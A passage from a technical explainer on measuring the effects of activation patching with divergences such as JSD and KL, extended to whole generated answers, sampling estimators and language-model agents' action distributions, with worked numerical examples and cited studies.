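The simplest way to find out whether the relevant part of the distribution changed, without discarding the rest, is to split the divergence by token. JSD is the most convenient measure for this because no token's contribution is negative. In the example with "the" and "central", JSD is 0.198 nats and each of those two words contributes half, so the patch did not change the probabilities of city names.

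Yan and colleagues studied movie recommendations in 50 scenarios. For each scenario, they compared a conversation containing hints about the user's identity with a matched neutral one that ended with the same request for five movies. They then copied the activation at the last token from the hinted run into the neutral run, one layer at a time, and measured how much of the JSD between the two runs each copy removed.

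In the high-divergence samples that were inspected, the top 20 tokens (out of 33,000 to 152,000) carried over 90% of the JSD. These tokens were the first pieces of movie titles associated with the hinted identity, not common function words, so the divergence in those samples did not come mainly from irrelevant changes. But the samples weren't chosen at random, and unimportant tokens could account for more of the divergence when two outputs hardly differ. Yan and colleagues left the 40% of samples with the lowest JSD out of their ranking of layers because patching reveals little when the two runs barely differ.

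The choice of divergence had little effect on that ranking. When Yan and colleagues replaced JSD with total variation or a symmetric version of KL, seven to nine of the top ten layers stayed the same. Their choice to set negative values to zero before averaging could matter more. A layer that removes 20% of the JSD on half the samples and adds 20% on the other half averages 10% instead of zero.

The other remedy is to name the relevant answers in advance and put everything else into a remainder. Applying the tail-bucket formula to both groups splits KL exactly into three parts. With A for the set of relevant answers and R for the remainder,

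KL = KL between the totals for A and R + p(A) × KL within A + p(R) × KL within R.

The KL within a group compares the tokens' shares of that group's probability. With Paris and Rome as the relevant answers, the three parts are:

| Part of forward KL | Clean and corrupted | Clean and patched | "the" and "central" swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total for Paris and Rome against everything else | 0.037 | 0.226 | 0 |
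| Paris against Rome | 0.715 | 0 | 0 |
| Among the other tokens | 0.001 | 0.014 | 0.896 |
| Total | 0.752 | 0.240 | 0.896 |

(The parts in the first column don't quite add up because of rounding.)

In the running example, the first two columns show the patch's effect much more clearly than the 68% recovery does. The corrupted prompt mostly changed the model's preference between Paris and Rome, and the patch restored that preference completely. The patch also moved probability away from both cities, which the corrupted prompt had hardly done.

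Like the logit difference, the second row depends only on the relative odds of Paris and Rome. A researcher who agrees with Heimersheim and Nanda can rank components by that row and use the other two to notice side effects. The first two rows add up to the KL over the relevant answers and a single remainder category, and this KL is zero for the harmless swap.

This remedy brings back part of the problem with single-action metrics, because somebody has to decide which tokens matter. London is in the remainder here, so the first row shows that probability left Paris and Rome but not where it went. When the remainder gains a lot of probability, it makes sense to split it by token too. The list of answers should also include different spellings and first pieces of each answer, because otherwise a shift from one spelling of "Paris" to another would look like a lost answer.

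### A large change can be harmless or even helpful

Even a divergence that comes entirely from relevant tokens does not indicate whether the model got better or worse. Felicio compared two ways of pruning Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, at the same divergence of 0.10 nats on GSM8K and nearly the same flip rate. Magnitude pruning, which removes the smallest weights, lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points. Wanda, which also factors in the size of each weight's inputs, raised it by 4.8 points.

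*Displacement Is Not Direction* has a simple formula for why this can happen. Suppose that a changed model and its reference disagree in correctness on V of N test questions, and that a fraction f of the disagreements are improvements. Then

new score = reference score + V × (2f − 1) / N.

When the patched and unpatched models disagree on 20 of 200 questions, the patched model's score is 5 percentage points lower if a quarter of the disagreements are improvements, the same if half are, and 5 points higher if three quarters are. KL divergence is informative about the number of disagreements, but often not about the fraction that are improvements.

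The paper tested this on 28 quantized versions of one Qwen model and 41 of Devstral, a coding model. Across all versions, higher KL went with lower benchmark scores (rank correlations of −0.72 for Qwen and −0.86 for Devstral). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, and neither was statistically significant. KL still tracked the number of disagreements in those groups, with correlations of 0.94 and 0.55. The cutoff for the close group was 0.064 nats for Qwen and 0.027 for Devstral, so a version at 0.05 nats would count as close for Qwen but not for Devstral.

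KL also did not reliably predict which of two answers to the same question was correct. On programming problems that exactly one of two Qwen versions solved, the successful version had the lower KL only 42% to 49% of the time, slightly below the 50% expected by chance.

The close groups had only 17 and 16 versions, so the results don't rule out a weak relationship. The paper also chose the limits so that the correlation inside them wouldn't be significant, which makes the result partly circular. A second analysis avoids this by defining the close group as versions that kept at least 99% of the original score, and there the correlations were −0.07 and −0.23. The authors are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes quantized models, including one in the study, so they have an interest in how people rank such models.

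These results come from compressed models, but the formula only involves counting, so it applies to patches too. It matters most when the reference run is often wrong, as in the chain-of-thought experiment. The divergence rises whether a patch corrects a wrong clean answer or replaces it with another wrong one.

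## Whole answers and agent actions

Every divergence so far compares two runs at a single position, but a language model usually writes many tokens. When the model works as an agent, software also turns its text into an action, such as pressing a button or moving one square. A patch can have a small effect on each token and still greatly change the whole answer. It can also change much of the wording without changing the action.

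### The chain rule for KL

A model generates an answer one token at a time, so the probability of the answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the tokens before it. The logarithm turns this product into a sum. If P and Q are the two runs' distributions over whole answers, ln(P(x)/Q(x)) is therefore the sum of the log-ratios of the tokens in x. Averaging under P gives the chain rule:

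KL(P || Q) = Σ E[ KL( p(· | prefix) || q(· | prefix) ) ].

The sum runs over positions, the prefix is everything before a position, and E averages over prefixes that P generates. Haoming Meng, Kexin Huang and colleagues (2026) give a full proof in *Sparse but Critical*. They handle answers of different lengths by letting the end-of-text token repeat forever, which adds nothing to the sum.

A patch that looks negligible at every position can still produce mostly different answers, because KL adds up over tokens. At an average of 0.01 nats per token, a 200-token answer has a KL of 2 nats. Pinsker's inequality limits the total variation to 0.07 for a single token at 0.01 nats, but its limit for the whole answer is 1, the largest value total variation can take. The Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit of 0.93 for the whole answer.

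The source of the prefixes also matters. Suppose the running example continues for one more token. After Paris, Rome or "other", the clean and patched runs give identical next-token probabilities. After London, the clean run gives a full stop 90% and a comma 10%, and the patched run does the reverse, so the KL is 1.758 nats in either direction.

| Direction | First token | Second token | Whole answer |
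|---|---|---|---|
| Forward | 0.240 | 0.08 × 1.758 = 0.141 | 0.381 |
| Reverse | 0.349 | 0.38 × 1.758 = 0.668 | 1.017 |

Forward KL gives little weight to what follows "London" because the clean run rarely writes it. The patched run writes it 38% of the time, so reverse KL rises from 1.5 times forward KL after one token to 2.7 times after two.

### What teacher forcing estimates

Under teacher forcing, the sum of the per-token forward KLs is an unbiased estimate of the forward KL between whole answers if the reference run generated the fixed text by sampling at temperature 1 without a top-k or top-p filter. If the patched run generated the text in the same way, the sum of the per-token reverse KLs is an unbiased estimate of the reverse KL between whole answers. The sum of forward KLs on text from the patched run does not estimate either whole-answer KL.

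Text from another source, such as Wikipedia, is fine for comparing patches on equal terms, but the sum then measures the divergence along that text rather than between the answers that the two runs would give. In the example, a fixed text that starts with "Paris" gives a total of 0.240 in the forward direction, which leaves out the disagreement after "London".

Averaging over positions can hide just as much. *Sparse but Critical* compares Qwen2.5-32B with versions of it trained by reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The base model and each trained version scored text that the trained version had generated. JSD was close to zero at more than 98% of positions with the SimpleRL training recipe and at more than 83% with DAPO.

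The researchers then tested whether the few remaining positions mattered. One model generated the answer, but the other supplied the token wherever the JSD between them exceeded a threshold. The table gives results on AIME 2024, a high-school mathematics competition, and counts only swaps that changed the token.

| Main model | Source of swapped tokens | Tokens changed per answer | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
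|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | SimpleRL | 38 (3.9%) | 8.2% | over 25% |
| SimpleRL | Original | 29 (5%) | 25.5% | under 8.3% |
| Original | DAPO | 280 (7.8%) | 8.2% | over 44% |
| DAPO | Original | 173 (10.1%) | 44.8% | under 8.5% |

So a few dozen tokens accounted for the whole gain from SimpleRL. Many of the swapped tokens looked interchangeable to a human reader, but they still changed how the rest of the answer went. These models were trained rather than patched, but in both cases a mean per-token divergence near zero doesn't show that the answers are alike. As with averages over prompts, a high percentile or a plot of the divergence along the text should accompany the mean.

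### Why JSD doesn't add up

Per-token JSDs don't generally add up to the JSD between whole answers, because JSD never exceeds ln 2 (about 0.693 nats), while their sum can exceed that limit when an answer has several tokens. Suppose an answer has two tokens. At each position, whatever came before, one run chooses A with probability 0.9 and B with probability 0.1, and the other run has these probabilities reversed. The JSD at each position is 0.368 nats, so the sum is 0.736 nats, which is above the maximum. The JSD between the two-token answers is 0.514 nats.

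The coin-toss game from earlier explains the difference. Before the first token, the odds are even. After seeing an A, a guesser is already 90% sure of the source, so the second token adds only 0.146 nats.

*Sparse but Critical* derives the exact rule. At each position the ordinary JSD gives way to a skewed one, which replaces the weights of ½ and ½ with α and 1 − α, both in the midpoint and in the average of the two KL terms. The weight depends on the prefix:

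α = P(prefix) / ( P(prefix) + Q(prefix) ).

α is the probability that the prefix came from P, given that a fair coin chose which run produced it. Each run supplies half of the prefixes in the average. After an A in the example, α is 0.9, and the skewed JSD equals the missing 0.146.

In the 200-token answer, each token's 0.01 nats of KL corresponds to about 0.0025 nats of JSD, which would add up to 0.5 nats. If the log-ratio of whole answers is roughly normal, the JSD between the models' distributions over whole answers is about 0.34 nats. A paper can still report the mean per-token JSD, as *Sparse but Critical* does in its experiments, as long as nobody multiplies it by the answer's length.

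The whole-answer JSD is easy to estimate from samples. The researcher generates answers from both runs, computes each answer's total probability under P and Q, and takes M(x) = ½ (P(x) + Q(x)). The estimate is half the average of ln(P/M) over P's answers plus half the average of ln(Q/M) over Q's. No single term can exceed ln 2, so one strange answer can't raise the estimate much.

### Estimating KL from sampled answers

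With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are about 10⁹⁴⁰ possible answers of 200 tokens, too many to sum over. The plain estimator samples answers from P and averages ln(P(x)/Q(x)). It is unbiased but noisy, and individual values can be negative even though KL can't be. For the first token in the running example, a sample from the clean run gives +0.405 for Paris or Rome, −1.558 for London and 0 for "other". The mean is 0.240 and the standard deviation is 0.533, so getting the standard error down to 10% of the mean takes about 490 samples.

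The log-ratio is noisier relative to the KL when the effect is small. When a patch changes the logits only slightly, the variance of the log-ratio is about twice the KL, so a token with a KL of 0.01 nats has a standard deviation of 0.14, or 14 times the KL. For an answer of 200 such tokens, the KL is 2 nats and the standard deviation is about 2, so roughly one answer in six gives a negative log-ratio.

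A common alternative is the k3 estimator, which *Sparse but Critical* credits to a 2020 blog post by John Schulman. With r = q(x)/p(x) for a token sampled from p, it averages

r − 1 − ln r.

The average of r under p is 1 (as long as p gives some probability to everything that q does), so the added r − 1 averages to zero and the estimator stays unbiased. It is also never negative, by the same inequality, ln r ≤ r − 1, that proves Gibbs' inequality. But its variance isn't always lower:

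| Case in the running example | True KL | Standard deviation, plain | Standard deviation, k3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forward, a tenth of the logit shift | 0.0015 | 0.053 | 0.0045 |
| Forward, full patch | 0.240 | 0.533 | 0.576 |
| Reverse, full patch | 0.349 | 0.948 | 0.329 |

For the weak patch, k3 is about twelve times as precise. For the full patch in the forward direction, it is slightly less precise, because London is 4.75 times as likely after the patch and the formula includes r itself. For whole answers, r can be very large. In the 200-token case, applying k3 to the complete answer raises the standard deviation from about 2 to about 7, if the log-ratio follows a bell curve. Applying k3 to each token and adding the results avoids this increase.

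Patching experiments rarely need either version, because the researcher has the logits. In *Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) sample the answer, compute the KL at each position exactly over the whole vocabulary, and add up the results. This is Rao-Blackwellization, a standard statistical technique that replaces a random quantity with its average given what is already known. The sum is unbiased by the chain rule, and none of its terms is negative. If every prefix has a KL of 0.01 nats, every sampled 200-token answer gives exactly 2 nats, while the plain estimator has a standard deviation of 2 nats.

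The remaining noise comes from which prefixes the sample contains. At each position, the exact KL can't have a higher variance than the sampled log-ratio, but the variance of the sum can be higher. In the two-token example, the exact per-token version gives 0.240 for 92% of samples and 1.998 for the 8% with London, so its standard deviation is 0.477. The plain estimator's standard deviation is only 0.381, because London's negative log-ratio at the first position usually cancels most of the positive one at the second. Such cancellation is unusual, so the exact per-token version is still the sensible default. Computing both from the same samples takes almost no extra compute.

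### From texts to actions

An agent's policy is its distribution over actions. Rahn, D'Oro and Bellemare (2024), in *Controlling Large Language Model Agents with Entropic Activation Steering*, define it as the result of two steps, in which the model generates a text and a parser extracts an action from it. The probability of an action is therefore the total probability of every text that parses to it:

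π(a) = Σ P(x), over all texts x that parse to a.

The probability of the token "left" at one position doesn't fully measure how likely the model is to take that action, since the model may reason first or phrase the same choice in many ways. Texts with no valid action should have their own category. If the researcher drops them, a patch that ruins the output format on most attempts can look harmless because only the remaining texts are compared.

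Merging texts into actions can lower the KL but never raise it. The tail-bucket formula applies with one bucket per action, so merging removes the KL between the two runs' text distributions within each action, averaged over the first run's action probabilities. Suppose a run chooses Button 2 using either of two wordings, each with probability 0.45, and chooses Button 1 with probability 0.10. A patch changes the probabilities of the two wordings to 0.80 and 0.10. The KL is 0.418 nats between texts and zero between actions. Merging can also lower JSD and total variation but not raise them, because an action contains no more information about which run produced it than the full text does. A small text divergence therefore guarantees a small action divergence, but the text divergence can be large even when the action probabilities don't change.

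Rahn and colleagues demonstrate this in practice, although they measured entropy rather than divergence. Their agent, Mixtral-8x7B, repeatedly chose between two buttons with random rewards. It tended to settle on one button early, even when both had the same average reward. For each prompt, the researchers generated 25 completions, extracted the actions and computed the entropy of the valid ones.

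Raising the sampling temperature spreads out the distribution over tokens, but it hardly changed the entropy over the agent's actions, even at temperatures where the model began to produce invalid output. Adding a steering vector at a middle layer raised action entropy considerably. The researchers built the vector by averaging past activations, weighted by how undecided the agent was at the time. A vector with the same numbers in shuffled order had no effect.

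Entropy suits their question of how undecided the agent is, but it can't replace a divergence. If an agent switches from choosing Button 1 90% of the time to choosing Button 2 90% of the time, its entropy stays the same, but the JSD between the two distributions is 0.368 nats.

### Sampling noise looks like an effect

Counting actions in sampled texts introduces a bias. Two samples from the same distribution almost never have identical counts, so the JSD between them is almost always positive. For small differences JSD is about ⅛ Σ d²/p, where d is the difference between the two observed shares of an action and p is its true probability. With n samples from each run, the average of d² is 2p(1 − p)/n. Summing over k actions gives an expected JSD of about

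(k − 1) / (4n).

With 5 actions and 20 samples per run, this is 0.05 nats, or a distance of about 0.22, even when there is no real difference between the two runs. The running example's patch has a distance of 0.261, which would be hard to distinguish from no effect.

| Samples per run | Expected JSD with no real difference | Its square root | JSD that chance exceeds 5% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
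| 20 | 0.05 | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.024 |
| 500 | 0.002 | 0.045 | 0.005 |

(The last column uses the fact that 4n times the JSD roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. This is unreliable when some actions are rare.)

KL works less well with counts. An action with a 10% probability is missing from a set of 20 samples about 12% of the time. If the reference sample contains that action, forward KL is then infinite. Smoothing has the same drawback here as before.

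A permutation test handles the bias without any formula:

1. Compute the JSD between the two sets of sampled actions.
2. Pool all the actions, shuffle them and split them into two new sets of the original sizes.
3. Compute the JSD between the new sets, and repeat the shuffling several thousand times.
4. Count how often a shuffled JSD is at least as large as the real one. Adding 1 to this count and to the number of shuffles, then dividing, gives the p-value.

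Testing more prompts doesn't remove the bias. The average JSD between identical runs over 100 prompts still has an expected value of 0.05 nats, but its standard error falls to about 0.0035, so an average of 0.06 would be fairly good evidence of a real effect. The researcher should shuffle actions within each prompt, since mixing actions from different prompts would make the comparison invalid. Actions from the same long interaction aren't independent, so in that case the researcher should shuffle whole interactions.

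### What the most likely action leaves out

The top action describes a policy well only if the agent always takes it. Suppose a patch raises an agent's probability of deleting a file from 2% to 10% at each step, and the agent otherwise continues working. The patch doesn't change the top action at any step, so the flip rate is zero. But over 50 steps, the chance of at least one deletion rises from 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ = 64% to 1 − 0.90⁵⁰ = 99.5%, and the expected number of deletions rises from one to five.

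The forward KL is only 0.051 nats per step, but by the chain rule it adds up over a sequence of actions. The ratio of the two runs' probabilities for a whole interaction includes the probabilities of the environment's responses, which cancel if the environment reacts to the same action in the same way in both runs. The KL for the whole interaction is then the sum of the KLs between actions at each step, averaged over the situations that the first agent gets into. Over 50 steps, that is 50 × 0.051 ≈ 2.6 nats.

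### Which situations count

An average over situations can mislead if its weights are poorly chosen. The blog post *Understanding and controlling a maze-solving policy network* (Turner, Mini and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the problem with a network that isn't a language model. The network takes a picture of a maze containing a piece of cheese and outputs probabilities for five actions (four moves and staying put). The researchers picked out 11 channels, or groups of activations, that seemed to track the cheese, and replaced these activations with ones from another maze. They then averaged the change in action probabilities over the squares of the maze, using a measure of change that one reader of the post identified as total variation.

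| Channels replaced | Same cheese location | Different cheese location |
|---|---|---|
| 11 "cheese" channels | 0.88% | 1.26% |
| 11 other channels | 0.60% | 0.54% |

If the channels carried only the cheese's location, the first number should be near zero. Turner found the results somewhat weaker than he would expect if the hypothesis were true. The post also notes a flaw in its statistic, which can't distinguish many tiny changes from a few large ones at central squares. The reader made the same objection, that many small changes in unimportant squares can obscure the ones that matter.

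For example, in a maze of 100 squares with one fork, a patch that shifts 40% of the probability at the fork and none elsewhere has an average shift of 0.4%. It therefore ranks below a patch that shifts 0.5% at every square.

The later paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (Mini, Grietzer and colleagues, 2023), looked only at decision squares, where the path to the cheese separates from the path to the top-right corner. The cheese was always near that corner during training. Across 200 mazes, replacing the cheese channels' activations with those from another maze changed the most likely action in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The ratio between the two conditions rose from 1.4 to 3.6.

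The paper changed the squares as well as the measure, so this result doesn't show that the top action is a better measure than total variation. Total variation at the decision squares alone might have shown the same contrast.

The reader suggested comparing the policies' stationary distributions, which describe where the agent spends its time in the long run under each policy. This would detect a change at one fork that sends the agent to a different corner. The chain rule weights squares by how often the agent visits them, which excludes squares it never reaches but gives a fork no extra weight for being a fork. When the outcome matters most, such as whether the agent reaches the cheese, comparing the probability of that outcome is more direct.

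### Forced choices during reasoning

When an agent has a short list of actions, reading their probabilities directly is faster than sampling whole texts. In *The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents*, Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026) had gpt-oss-20b, an open reasoning model, move through a text version of a grid with a key and a locked door. They cut off its reasoning at some point, forced it to answer, and read the probabilities of the four moves from the logits. This gives a complete action distribution without sampling noise, but only for that one piece of reasoning, whereas the agent's policy is the average over all the reasoning it might have produced.

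The text of the reasoning strongly affected these forced choices. Okcu and colleagues added a sentence claiming that the second-ranked move was correct in 201 cases where the model eventually made a different move. The model always switched to the second-ranked move when its probability for the eventual move was below 0.7, and switched 62.5% of the time when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the top move in 9.6% of cases.

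Editing activations worked far less well. The edits covered up to 12 of the last reasoning tokens, where a trained readout could predict quite accurately how settled the model's decision was. Adding a direction associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as adding a random direction of equal length. Swapping in a small part of the activations from another decision never produced the intended move, while swapping in the entire state of those tokens did so in 20.8% of cases at the most effective layer.

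The matching 3.6% is good evidence that this edit didn't control the choice. It is weaker evidence that the edit had no directed effect, because an edit succeeds only if the intended move becomes the most probable one. If two moves have probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05, adding 2 to the second move's logit raises its probability to 0.28, which counts as a failure. If the second move starts at 0.40, the same change raises it to 0.83, which counts as a success. Okcu and colleagues say their results show only that the edits they tried don't reliably control the action, not that the information is unused.

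All four probabilities were available, so the full distributions could be compared without running the model again. A JSD above zero wouldn't be enough to show that the chosen direction has a specific effect, since a random direction can also change the distribution. It would be more useful to test whether the intended move gains more probability from the chosen direction than from random ones.
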